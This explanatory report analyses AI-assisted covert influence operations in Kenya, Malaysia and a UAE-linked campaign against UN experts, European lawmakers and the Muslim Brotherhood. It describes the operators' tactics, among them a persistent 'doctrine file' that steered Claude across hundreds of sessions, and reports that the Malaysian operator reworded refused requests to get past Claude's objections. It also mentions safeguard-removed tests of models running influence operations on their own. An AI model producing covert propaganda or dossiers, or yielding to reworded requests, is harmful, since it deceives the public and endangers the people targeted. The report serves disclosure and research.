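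Anthropic writes that it removed "the account and the organization behind it", which appears to contradict its statement a few paragraphs earlier that it had not identified the organisation responsible. The most likely explanation is that the word has two meanings here. On Anthropic's platform, an "organization" is an administrative unit that groups a customer's users and billing. Anthropic could have closed one of these without learning who had commissioned the posts.

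The Kenyan press mostly kept to these limits. A Capital FM story in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported under a separate heading that Anthropic had found no evidence of government involvement. It added that nothing established government funding. That is a reasonable reading, although Anthropic does not discuss funding specifically. The phrase "Pro-Government Propaganda" in the Techweez headline describes the content accurately, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the government produced the posts.

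### Kenyan law and election rules

No Kenyan statute deals with astroturfing by name. Several laws cover parts of what GTG-54004 did, but whether most of the election rules apply depends on who acted and when.

The Elections Act of 2011 contains an Electoral Code of Conduct for parties, candidates and their agents, which the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) can enforce with warnings and fines. Its main duties apply during the election period, which begins when the commission publishes formal notice of the election. In May 2026, the commission said it had not published this notice for 2027, according to Radio Generation's *IEBC warns politicians against reckless claims targeting 2027 vote integrity*, so the operator was probably working before these duties applied. Even during the election period, the commission would need to show that an unidentified marketer was acting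 for a party or candidate.

The Election Offences Act of 2016 restricts the use of public resources for campaigning and bars governments from advertising their achievements during the election period. Fifty posts thanking a minister for cheaper electricity would come close to such advertising if a ministry had paid for them. Anthropic found no sign that one did, and a prosecutor would again have the problem that the posts came before the election period.

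Campaign finance rules could reveal who paid for an operation even when its posts are lawful. Parliament passed an Election Campaign Financing Act in 2013 to limit spending and require disclosure, but in 2021 the National Assembly rejected the limits the electoral commission proposed for the 2022 election. Unless working rules are in place before August 2027, a politician could pay for a campaign like this one without having to declare it.

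The criminal law is broader. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 made it an offence to intentionally publish false, misleading or fictitious data so that others treat it as authentic. The penalty was a fine of up to five million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both. The High Court upheld the provision in 2020, but the Bloggers Association of Kenya appealed, so whether prosecutors could still use it depends on the outcome.

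It would be an awkward fit in any case, because the tariff withdrawal happened and a prediction that an alliance will collapse is an opinion. A prosecutor would therefore have to argue that the invented speakers were the fictitious data. If a court accepted this, it would set a precedent against anonymous and pseudonymous accounts in general, many of which belong to government critics with good reasons to hide their names. Requiring people to disclose who paid for a political post would address the deception more directly, without restricting unpaid anonymous speech.

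### Reactions and the declaration with Anthropic

The Capital FM story, published the day after Anthropic's report, quoted no response from Wandayi, the opposition, the government or the IEBC. On 27 August, the commission had already dismissed separate claims of political interference, corruption and voter suppression as false and unsubstantiated, according to *IEBC rejects Gachagua's claims, defends 2027 polls preparations* (Tongola, 2026). Odongo wrote in *Propaganda machine*, a feature in the Standard, that bots, deepfakes and coordinated online campaigns were exposing gaps in electoral preparedness.

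Opposition politicians had been accusing the government's side of online deception long before Anthropic published:

- In February 2025, Eugene Wamalwa, who leads one of the alliance's parties, claimed that the government was using AI to discredit the opposition. Kenyans.co.ke's *Eugene Wamalwa Claims Govt is Using AI to Target Opposition* reported that he was referring to fake letters and photos of Kalonzo Musyoka, another of the alliance's leaders.
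- In September 2025, Musyoka himself blamed bloggers from Ruto's coalition for false reports that he had left the presidential race, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Kalonzo Denies Stepping Down from 2027 Presidential Race* (2025).
- In July 2026, a senior member of Musyoka's party called claims of a meeting between Musyoka and Ruto a "deep fake" and accused the government of spreading them, as Obuya (2026), in *Wiper dismisses Kalonzo-Ruto meeting claims as 'deep fake'*, reported.

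Anthropic's findings partly support these politicians' claims. Someone was using AI to write covert posts against the opposition, but Anthropic found nothing to show that it was the government, and the posts it describes were text, unlike the letters and photos Wamalwa complained about. *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (Global Voices, 2025) does, however, report that during the 2025 protests, pro-government actors fabricated protest images with foreign flags and used face-swaps to discredit opposition leaders.

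On 22 September, twelve days after its report appeared, Anthropic signed a joint declaration on responsible AI with the Kenyan government in New York. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed for Kenya, and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, signed for the company. The declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses, AI safety and evaluation, and applications in education and health, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Kenyan law will govern any government data used in later programmes. The declaration comes with no funding, according to Diarra's *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (2026).

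Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, drew attention to the timing with a headline that described Kenya as "named" in the threat report. Kenya and Anthropic had presumably been negotiating before 10 September, but the published case gives little reason to think this made Anthropic gentler about the government. Anthropic could have left out a small operation that reached almost nobody, but it published the case and called the operator pro-government.

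The conflict of interest could become more serious as the election approaches, because Anthropic may have to investigate other accounts that favour Ruto's coalition while its staff are working with his ministries. The declaration lets each ministry or agency develop its own programme with the company. None of the fields of cooperation that Capital FM lists is specifically about elections.

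## How did the UAE-linked operation target UN experts and the Muslim Brotherhood?

According to Anthropic, one person in the GTG-84002 operation used a Claude account to attack the Muslim Brotherhood on social media, prepare testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, and compile files on European lawmakers, journalists and UN experts. Anthropic linked the work to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

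The UAE has long campaigned against the Brotherhood, and UN experts have accused the UAE of supporting one side in the war in Sudan. This background helps explain the choice of targets.

### The UAE and the Muslim Brotherhood

The Muslim Brotherhood began in Egypt in 1928 as a Sunni movement that wanted Islam to guide politics as well as private life. It has since inspired parties, charities and mosques in many countries, and their ties to one another are loose and often disputed. An accuser can therefore call almost any Muslim organisation part of the Brotherhood's "network", and the organisation will struggle to disprove it.

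The UAE's rulers regard the Muslim Brotherhood as a threat. It offers a religious basis for political authority without hereditary rule, and its candidate won Egypt's presidential election in 2012, after the Arab Spring uprisings. In 2013 an Emirati court convicted 69 people, many with ties to a local Islamist group called al-Islah, of plotting against the government. Human rights organisations called the trial unfair. The UAE put the Brotherhood on its terrorist list in 2014.

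Emirati officials describe this policy as a fight against extremism. Al Hussein (2026), in *The UAE's Internationalist Authoritarianism*, argued that Abu Dhabi uses the issue of political Islam to stifle dissent at home and abroad and sides with anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant rhetoric from the Western populist right. Her essay appeared on the site of DAWN, a campaign group founded by the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and strongly critical of Gulf governments.

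The UAE had reportedly used contractors for this campaign before. European Investigative Collaborations' *Abu Dhabi Secrets* reported that the UAE government hired Alp Services, a Swiss private intelligence company, to spy on citizens of 18 countries. Alp sent Emirati intelligence the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations, which it labelled part of the Brotherhood's network in Europe. Thirteen news organisations took part in the investigation, according to Bridge Initiative's *Alp Services* (2024), a factsheet from Georgetown University. The New Arab's *UAE 'paid Swiss firm' over €5 million* (2023) reported that the UAE paid at least €5.7 million for the work. GTG-84002 resembles this earlier project in several ways, including its interest in Europe and its use of files on individuals.

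### Sudan's war and the accusations against the UAE

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, jointly removed the country's civilian leaders in 2021 and went to war with each other in April 2023. Aid workers say more than 200,000 people have died, and more than 12 million have fled their homes, according to Estado de Minas' *Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026), a Portuguese version of an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story. UN investigators have documented serious abuses by both sides. In February 2026 they reported that the RSF's atrocities during its capture of the Darfur city of El Fasher bore "hallmarks of genocide", according to JURIST's *HRW urges Germany to confront UAE over role in Sudan atrocities* (2026).

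UN experts and others have repeatedly accused the UAE of supporting the RSF. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* reports that Colombian private military contractors, apparently hired by a company in the UAE, passed through UAE military bases. According to JURIST's summary of that investigation, the company, Global Security Services Group, had recruited hundreds of contractors since 2024 to fight alongside the RSF, and some were in El Fasher when the city fell in October 2025.

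In early September 2026, days before Anthropic published its report, the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Sudan said that private companies, intermediaries and recruiters in countries including the UAE and Colombia had sent personnel, weapons and training to the RSF through Chad, Libya and Somalia, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026). That finding is about private actors, so it is narrower than Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the Emirati state provides military support. The UAE denies providing any.

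The Brotherhood is linked to this war through the army's allies. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019, took power with the help of an Islamist movement that grew out of the Sudanese Brotherhood, and Islamist fighters have fought on the army's side in the current war. In September 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned one of their brigades for obstructing peace and working with Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Davies (2026), in *Sudan*, recounted the sanctions in an opinion piece that supported designating the Sudanese Brotherhood a terrorist group. The army denies links to the Brotherhood.

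This connection helps anyone who wants to defend the UAE. If people see the war mainly as a struggle against Islamists, the RSF and its suppliers look better, and critics of the UAE look naive or worse. This is probably why one operator could treat the Brotherhood, Sudan and the UN's experts as one job. Many people also make the argument about Islamists sincerely and under their own names.

### How experts and NGOs take part in the Human Rights Council

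The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states that meets in Geneva, cannot impose sanctions, but it can set up investigations, such as the fact-finding mission on Sudan. It also appoints Special Rapporteurs, who report to the Council and discuss their findings with it in an "interactive dialogue". The Council considered a report on Eritrea in this way at its 62nd session, in June and July 2026.

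Special Rapporteurs receive no UN salary and cannot compel a government to act. Their influence depends largely on their reputation for independence. A file that makes one of them look biased could weaken that expert's report without rebutting any of its findings.

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can take part, for example by submitting written statements. The UN circulates these "as received", without editing or checking them, but each one carries a UN heading and document number, so a casual reader could easily mistake it for the UN's own findings. African Centre for Democracy and Human Rights Studies' *Situation of Human Rights in the Sudan* (2026) is an ordinary example. The centre and a partner organisation submitted it on 24 May, and the UN issued it on 5 June.

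NGOs can also speak. For the dialogue on Sudan, the UN Human Rights Council (2026) asked them to register online and gave every speaker a minute and a half. Many publish their text afterwards, as Human Rights Watch did with *Sudan* (2026). An accredited NGO can choose who speaks for it, and NGOs commonly give their place to a witness or a small local group that has no accreditation of its own. This is often the only way for people from a war zone to address the Council, but it makes it harder for listeners to know who prepared a speech.

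Governments had been using these arrangements for years to pass their messages through apparently independent NGOs before language models could write the speeches. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, analysed 106 NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and found that 59 had close connections to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. People in Geneva call such groups GONGOs, or government-organised non-governmental organisations. The Indian Chronicles network, which Nimmo used as an example of a Category Six operation, also worked there. Swissinfo's *Report reveals targeted operation to serve Indian interests at the UN* described accusations that India-linked organisations had used the Council to promote an anti-Pakistan and anti-China narrative.

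### Deadshot and the doctrine file

The operator reached Claude through a private platform, where the model worked under the name "Deadshot". Anthropic calls Deadshot an AI persona, which here means a role that the operator's instructions gave the model. Deadshot was apparently an assistant for internal work, not one of the fake people the public saw. By Anthropic's account, the call for an operation against the Brotherhood was in a private file. Estado de Minas attributed the call to a virtual personality, which readers could take to mean that Deadshot campaigned in public.

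The operator had built what Anthropic calls the "master doctrine file" into the platform's setup. Across hundreds of sessions, the file gave Claude the same mission, a "coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" to break up the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. A language model usually starts a new session without information from the previous one, unless the software around it supplies it. With the file, Claude would begin a session about a journalist and another about a UN speech with the same goals and the same view of who the enemies were.

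In each session, the operator then added a topic from the news, and Claude used it with the doctrine to produce documents in several formats, including testimony, profiles of individual targets and briefs that looked like official intelligence products. Anthropic saw doctrine files in other influence operations too, and says they let people produce consistent content without coordinating or even knowing one another. Here it describes only one person, so the benefit was probably consistency across very different tasks. A contradiction between the social media posts and the UN testimony might have attracted attention.

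The mission statement shows what the operator wanted, or at least wanted a reader of the file to believe, but it is poor evidence of what the operation could do. One person with 300 accounts was not going to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, a movement with branches across the Muslim world, and ambitious goals are easy to write down. The five lines of work that Anthropic lists give a better idea of the operation's scale.

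### Fake influencers and #SudanIslamists

The operator built and managed a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts across several social media platforms. The Malaysian platform had about three times as many accounts but seems to have used them mainly to inflate likes and views. Influencer accounts take more work to make convincing because each one has to look like a person whose opinions are worth following.

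On 4 June 2026, accounts on X used the hashtag #SudanIslamists to post near-identical graphics linking the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region. This is the only dated public activity in Anthropic's account, and it came eleven days before the Human Rights Council opened a session that discussed Sudan on its first day. The timing may be a coincidence, because a network like this could have run a hashtag campaign every week. The network was not especially careful, since near-identical graphics make accounts easier to connect, as DFRLab found with repeated text in Kenya.

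According to Anthropic, the operator funded the network, and internal reports called its "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic treats this as an admission that the operation was hiding state direction. The phrase alone would not show that, since a public relations agency might say the same about influencers who really are independent. It is much stronger evidence when the person praising the accounts' independence also pays for and coordinates them.

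It is not clear whether the money paid for 300 invented profiles or 300 people willing to post on request. Invented profiles might have needed little more than accounts and some software, while real people would have needed regular payments. Anthropic calls the accounts "inauthentic", which fits invented profiles better, but the Kenyan trade in paid influencers shows that the two can be hard to tell apart.

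### Borrowed organisations

The operation also included a front NGO, which Anthropic says copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that a state had written.

A copied name is more convincing than an invented one because anyone who looks it up finds a real organisation with staff and past work, and may stop checking there. A journalist who looks up an invented organisation will find a new website and little else. A Swiss identity is particularly useful for work at the UN because so many human rights organisations have offices in Geneva. The copying harms the real organisation, whose staff may have to explain reports they have never seen. People who have been misled once may also distrust its genuine work.

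An earlier human rights group also had hidden support from the UAE. The Global Network for Rights and Development, established in Norway in 2008, received millions of dollars from "mysterious sources" in the UAE and took an unusually favourable view of human rights there, according to al-bab's *New rights group rises from the ashes of GNRD* (2017). At one point it had more than 100 staff, with offices in countries including Switzerland and Sudan, but it went bankrupt in 2016. Copying an existing group is cheaper than funding one like this because it needs no offices and hardly any staff, but the real group can expose the copy at any time.

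Anthropic also says the operator impersonated a real Sudanese human rights organisation to present testimony to the UN. This may have been a second organisation, or both descriptions may refer to one Sudanese group based in Switzerland. Anthropic mentions the Swiss organisation in its list of activities and the Sudanese one in its key findings, but never mentions the two together. Its list of trends refers to the impersonation of "a human rights organization", which slightly suggests there was only one, but the list only gives examples.

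### The ghost-written testimony

The operator wrote complete speeches for two named individuals to give at the Council's 62nd session. The instructions for the speeches barred any mention of the UAE. Anthropic concludes that the purpose was to pass off material serving a party to the conflict as the words of independent local witnesses at the UN. Anthropic does not name the party, which is presumably the RSF, since Sudan's army-led government is one of the UAE's main accusers.

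The restriction makes sense given what happened at the session. GICJ's *Sexual Violence*, a summary by the Geneva International Centre for Justice, an NGO, reports that Sudan's representative called for an end to foreign support for militias, notably by the UAE. The UAE's representative rejected "false declarations" against the country. The UAE could therefore defend itself openly, but listeners expect a delegate to defend their own government. A Sudanese witness who blamed the other side and never mentioned the UAE would give them no reason to suspect an Emirati interest.

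States would also soon have to decide whether to renew the fact-finding mission's mandate, which the Council had extended by one year in October 2025. Testimony from apparent victims or local activists might have influenced how some delegations saw the war and the mission. This is only a plausible motive, because Anthropic does not report that the speeches discussed renewal.

The speeches were probably very short. If the operator meant them for a dialogue like the one on Sudan, each would have had a minute and a half, enough for around 200 to 250 words. Almost anyone could write both in an afternoon. Finding two credible speakers and an accredited organisation to register them would have been much harder, and Anthropic's account does not describe how the operator planned to do either.

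It is also unclear how much the two people knew. They might have agreed to read a script for money, or been sincere activists who thought a colleague was helping them with a draft, or the operator might have used their names without asking. Rights groups often help witnesses fit a terrible experience into 90 seconds, so ghost-writing is not in itself dishonest in this setting. The deception Anthropic describes is that a state-linked author chose the content and hid that from the listeners, and perhaps from the speakers.

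### Files on lawmakers, journalists and UN experts

The operator also compiled detailed personal files on 18 of the European Parliament's 720 members and on a number of prominent journalists. Anthropic does not publish the names or say how the operator chose them. Members who work on Sudan, the Gulf or Islamist movements would be obvious candidates.

Profiling politicians can be legitimate. Lobbying firms in Brussels keep notes on how politicians vote and what they care about, and a government may want to know which of them would listen to its case. Notes on a politician's family or private finances would suggest a different purpose. Anthropic's terms, "personal files" and "targeting lists", suggest a hostile one, but Anthropic gives no example of what a file contained. Journalists are more exposed than politicians because a file that identifies their contacts could endanger people who spoke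 to them in confidence.

Anthropic is clearer about the dossiers on Special Rapporteurs, which it calls "counter-accountability dossiers" and says concerned experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Estado de Minas went slightly further, reporting that the dossiers were meant to discredit the experts. That is a reasonable interpretation, since a covert file on a critic has few other uses, but Anthropic does not use those words in its description of the case.

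A government that disagrees with a Special Rapporteur can openly reply to the report, dispute the evidence and speak in the Council's debate. A dossier on the expert personally does not address the evidence, and it can have an effect without being made public. An official could show it privately to another country's diplomats, and the expert would have no chance to correct it. Anthropic says the operator prepared several products for direct delivery to senior UAE officials, but it does not specify whether these included the dossiers.

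### The link to UAE officials

Anthropic says it linked the operation "with high confidence to UAE government officials". It bases this mainly on the doctrine file, which listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and on several products the operator prepared for direct delivery to them. Anthropic also says the operator funded the social media network, but that does not by itself show where the money came from.

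A list of intended recipients is good evidence of whom the operator was working for, or hoping to work for. A consultant without a contract could put a minister's name on a plan to try to sell it, just as the Malaysian platform may have promoted Anwar Ibrahim to attract people around him. But this operator ran hundreds of sessions and paid for a network of accounts, which would be a lot to do without a contract. It is also unlikely that someone was trying to frame the UAE, because the names were in a private file on the operator's own platform, and an impostor would have had to rely on Anthropic finding it.

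The published evidence therefore supports a link to the UAE fairly well, but it gives less support to the case study's heading, which calls the operation "UAE-directed". Direction means that officials gave instructions or at least approved the work, and the published evidence includes no instruction, reply or payment from an official. Anthropic may have seen such evidence in the account's history. NATO StratCom COE's spectrum of state responsibility would place an official who only received the reports some way from one who ordered them.

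News coverage made the attribution less clear. Al-Monitor, which carried AFP's English story, kept to Anthropic's wording about a link to officials. The Portuguese version in Estado de Minas said that Anthropic attributed the operation to the Emirati government with a high degree of certainty. These claims differ because an official may act for a ministry or an intelligence service, but also for a faction or a personal interest. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler, so "the government" could mean the federal government or that of a single emirate. Anthropic does not identify the officials, their institutions or the person who ran the account.

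The finding was commercially awkward for Anthropic to publish because Abu Dhabi is one of its investors, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*.

### Responses

Emirati authorities did not immediately reply when AFP asked them about Anthropic's findings, according to Estado de Minas. The UAE denies giving the RSF military support, but that denial does not cover the separate allegation that officials were behind a covert campaign.

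AFP's story contained no response from the UN, any Special Rapporteur or the organisations whose identities the operator had copied, perhaps partly because Anthropic did not name the rapporteurs or organisations. A Swiss NGO cannot publicly object to a copy of itself unless it knows it was copied. Special Rapporteurs who have criticised the UAE over Sudan might suspect that a dossier on them exists, but they would have nothing specific to rebut.

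Anthropic says it shared indicators with industry partners. It doesn't mention warning the UN or the people in the files, although it may have done so privately. A private warning would probably help the victims more than a public one. Once warned, the Swiss organisation could tell its contacts to ignore the false reports, and UN staff could check who had registered to speak in the organisation's name.

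Anthropic has good reason not to publish the names of the two Sudanese people who were meant to deliver pro-RSF testimony, because naming them could put them or their relatives in serious danger, even if they had never agreed to take part. At the June session, the chair of the fact-finding mission said the army had arrested journalists, lawyers and human rights workers whom it suspected of collaborating with the RSF, according to GICJ. He also said the RSF had arrested 17 people, including humanitarian workers, whose whereabouts remain unknown.

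### Did anyone deliver the testimony?

Anthropic contradicts itself on whether the speeches reached the Council. In its list of trends in influence operations, it refers to "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says only that the operator wrote the testimonies "with the goal of having them delivered". It adds there that it cannot confirm whether any reached their intended audiences.

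The two statements are hard to reconcile. A speech given in a Council meeting reaches the delegates in the room, who are its most obvious audience. The intended audience could have been someone else, such as a European ministry, but nothing in the case study suggests this. More likely, the list of trends was condensed in a way that made a planned speech sound like one that took place. Journalists mostly relied on the more careful version. Sergie (2026), in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, described testimony "to be used at the UN", and AFP reported that Anthropic could not determine whether it had reached its recipients.

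The UN's public records make it possible to look for the speeches. The session ran from 15 June to 7 July 2026, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), and there were two long discussions of Sudan:

- On 15 June, the Council held its dialogue with the fact-finding mission. UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 62* (2026) lists one civil society speaker among the opening statements, and UN Web TV's *2nd Meeting* (2026) lists 16 more NGO speakers later in the dialogue.
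- On 3 July, the Council held an urgent debate on the city of El Obeid. UN Web TV's *Urgent debate on the human rights situation in and around El Obeid* (2026) lists another 16 NGO speakers, as well as the UAE's ambassador.

The civil society speech in the opening part of the dialogue can be ruled out as one of the two ghost-written speeches. According to GICJ, the speaker called for an investigation of allegations against the UAE, and the operator had made sure that neither ghost-written speech mentioned the country.

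Readers cannot identify the other speeches from the lists, because Anthropic has published neither the two names nor any of the text. If a speech doesn't mention the UAE, that proves very little, because someone with 90 seconds to talk about famine or sexual violence may not have had time to discuss foreign governments. It would be wrong to treat an appearance on either list as a sign of involvement, and guesses could harm genuine activists.

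The speeches may also have been meant for another meeting. The Council held 29 interactive dialogues, three enhanced ones and five panel discussions during the session, according to GICJ's *HRC 62*. A speaker could have raised Sudan in a discussion of violence against women, for example, or at an NGO side event, for which the UN may have no recording. Finding nothing in the two Sudan discussions would therefore not prove that the testimony went unused.

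Anthropic could do this check much more easily than anyone else because it has the names and the drafts, and the UN publishes video of the Council's meetings and lists of speakers. A name on a list would show only that the person spoke, but a close match between the recorded words and the draft would leave little doubt that the person had used it. Anthropic could also give the drafts to the UN in confidence for its staff to compare, which would correct the record without exposing the two people.

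## What did Claude do for the operators, and what did it refuse?

Claude wrote software and processed data for the Malaysian platform, wrote large numbers of natural-sounding posts for the Kenyan marketer, and did research and drafting for the UAE-linked operator. As far as Anthropic's descriptions show, people chose the cause and the message in all three operations. Anthropic reports refusals only in the Malaysian case, and those refusals did not stop the work.

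### Who decided what

The Malaysian operators used Claude mainly for software engineering. It helped them build the dashboards, the constituency targeting system and the software that ran the fake accounts. This software would keep working even if the operators lost access to Claude, except for the parts that needed a language model each time they ran, such as the rewriting of news articles. The operators could switch those parts to another company's model.

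People made the commercial and political decisions. They set the number of artificial views for each target, chose which politician the dossiers would accuse and decided to approach MCMC. It is less clear who picked race, religion and royalty as targeting themes, but anyone who follows Malaysian politics could have thought of them without Claude's help.

The Kenyan operator had settled the core messages in advance, so Claude had even less to decide. In the sessions that began with 50 drafts, Claude did little more than copy-edit.

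The UAE-linked operator gave Claude the widest range of tasks. Some of them involved a little planning, since writing a profile or a brief means deciding what to include. But Anthropic describes the doctrine files as the operator's own and "pre-made", and the operator supplied the topics. The operator also instructed Claude to keep the UAE out of the speeches, the one tactical choice that Anthropic describes in detail. Anthropic does not say who picked the 18 members of the European Parliament. If Claude suggested some of the names, it helped choose the operation's targets, which would be a much more serious contribution than wording.

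In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic observes that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results, and that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions. The same seems true of the influence operations. A person directed the UAE-linked operation throughout, and it was arguably the most harmful of the three because it targeted individual critics and the UN's investigations of a war.

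### What changed after 2025

The influence-as-a-service network that Anthropic described in April 2025 gave Claude more control from moment to moment than any of these three operations did. Claude chose how more than 100 accounts reacted to other people's posts, kept each invented persona consistent across platforms, and wrote the persona's replies in the right language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the results. According to Anthropic, the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. The operator promoted moderate political views over a long period and did not try to go viral. The clients were all outside the United States, and their messages resembled those of state-linked campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm state involvement.

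By 2026, operators were giving Claude more kinds of work. The 2025 network consisted of accounts and their posts, while the Malaysian platform also had voter data, a news site and dossiers. The UAE-linked operator was preparing material for a UN meeting. Anthropic also describes a shift from individual prompts to stored instructions such as the doctrine file.

The Malaysian platform's artificial views were cruder than the 2025 method, so this was not simply a move towards more autonomy. Other cases in the 2026 report went further. For example, staff of the Iranian opposition media used Claude to hold live conversations in the name of a real activist, whose contacts apparently did not know.

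Anthropic calls the operations it has found since 2025 "larger, more sophisticated". This description may well be right, but Anthropic's evidence is one published case from 2025 and nine that it selected in 2026. Its investigators may also have become better at finding complicated operations.

### How much did Claude add?

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an actor did with AI than it would have done without it. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of the work, where depth means roughly how thorough or skilled the work was. Measuring uplift would require data on a comparable operation that did not use AI, or on the same operator's work before and after adopting AI. Anthropic has published neither for these three cases, nor any figures for the hours or money that Claude saved.

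Anthropic's report says that AI let actors with few resources work at a far larger scale than they could manage alone, and that producing doctrine manuals, dossiers and target databases "would otherwise need a staffed program office". Anthropic's investigators saw the work, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they could not observe how well the same people would have done without Claude or with a competing model.

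The estimates in the table rest on the tasks that Anthropic describes. None of them is a measurement.

| Operation | What it would probably have needed without AI | Speed | Scale | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A few programmers, a data analyst and someone to rewrite news, perhaps for several months | Large gain in building the software | Small for the fake accounts, larger for the news site | Moderate, from profiling every constituency |
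| Kenya | One copywriter, or influencers who wrote their own posts | Minutes per batch instead of an hour or two | Small, since someone still had to publish the posts | Little or none |
| UAE | A small office with researchers, a speechwriter and a manager | Large gain in drafting | One person could run five lines of work | Possibly large, if the documents were accurate |

The Kenyan estimate is the easiest to check with arithmetic. A copywriter who takes two minutes per post would finish 50 in an hour and 40 minutes. Claude saved the operator most of that time. That is useful to a busy marketer, but it would hardly determine whether a client could afford a campaign.

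The most striking number in the Malaysian case is the thousand fake accounts, but AI probably contributed less to them than to any other part of the operation. Businesses were selling artificial likes and views long before language models could write software. Claude may have made such a system cheaper to build, but this kind of operation was already possible.

The UAE-linked operator probably gained the most, because research and drafting in several formats normally take people with different skills. But a wealthy government could already buy such work, as the €5.7 million that the UAE reportedly paid Alp Services suggests. That sum is not a fair price comparison, because Alp also did investigative work that Claude could not have done. For a client with that much money, secrecy may matter more than savings. One person with a language model needs fewer colleagues, so fewer people could reveal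 the operation. But using Claude also put the doctrine file and the drafts where an American company's investigators could find them.

People often compare AI-assisted operations with Russia's Internet Research Agency, but comparing the volume of content makes AI look more powerful than it is. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2025 paper, puts the agency's team at 400 people and its output at almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, during the 2016 US election. The Kenyan operator could have matched that weekly count with 20 batches. However, the agency's staff also made memes, wrote blogs and maintained fake personas across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and a batch of short posts replaces very little of that work.

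### A propaganda site before and after AI

Better evidence comes from an operation whose output is on record from both before and after the change. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, in *Generative propaganda*. The site mixed invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, with a steady supply of articles taken from elsewhere, which made it look like a working newsroom.

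Until September 2023, the site copied those articles word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere that day. One of the new articles contained a stray note that it came from OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The researchers therefore knew almost exactly when the operators had adopted AI.

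The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many a day after it adopted AI. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline. Comparing with the slow months would have made the increase look bigger.

This increase probably happened because the operators had more articles to choose from. Faster writing cannot explain much of it, because copying an article takes seconds. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the slant they wanted, and only a few partisan sites published those. Afterwards, they could take a story from Fox News or Russian state media and have the model translate it if necessary and add the slant. Notes that the model left in some articles show instructions to favour Republicans or to be cynical about NATO.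 Other notes contain scores for an article's importance, which suggests that the operators also used AI to decide what to publish.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used software to sort the words in the articles into 28 topics, then gave each article an entropy score, which is higher when the text is spread more evenly over several topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that individual articles mixed more topics. It doesn't measure the range of the whole site, because a site that covered many subjects in single-topic articles would still have a low average. The longer list of sources is more direct evidence that the site as a whole had broadened.

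The extra output did not obviously lower the articles' quality. In a survey experiment with 880 American adults, articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch were about equally persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible.

The study has no comparison site that went without AI, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. The researchers also do not know what the operation cost. Still, after the switch to AI, DC Weekly worked very much like Malaysia Pulse, which also rewrote real reporting and published it under invented names. Claude plausibly helped the Malaysian site in a similar way, by producing more usable articles in wording that a search for copied text would not find. The result is much weaker evidence about the Kenyan posts or the UAE-linked dossiers.

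For 2026, Anthropic reports how much the operators produced with Claude but not how much they produced before using it. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The man in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, using a program that requested them in fixed batches. One person probably could not have written all that by hand while also running the rest of the operation, but how much he would have produced without Claude is unknown.

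Anthropic has also begun to test whether a model could run an influence operation with no human help. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that only two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks with their safeguards removed. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. About four months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people and partly because the test appeared saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to reveal much about a model's limits. Because these tests measure what a model can do alone, they do not show how much Claude helped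 operators who directed the work themselves and had to use it with its safeguards on.

### The refusals in the Malaysian case

According to Anthropic, Claude refused some of the Malaysian operator's requests completely and others in part. It identified one of the dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator reworded the requests and carried on. Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused or how many similar ones it accepted, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate.

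The refusals may have done some good, since a dossier with milder wording could be less damaging to the politician it accuses. But Anthropic says the operator kept building towards "the same capability", which suggests the benefit was small. Objecting to the term "psychological operation" doesn't protect anyone if Claude then helps with the same plan under a blander name.

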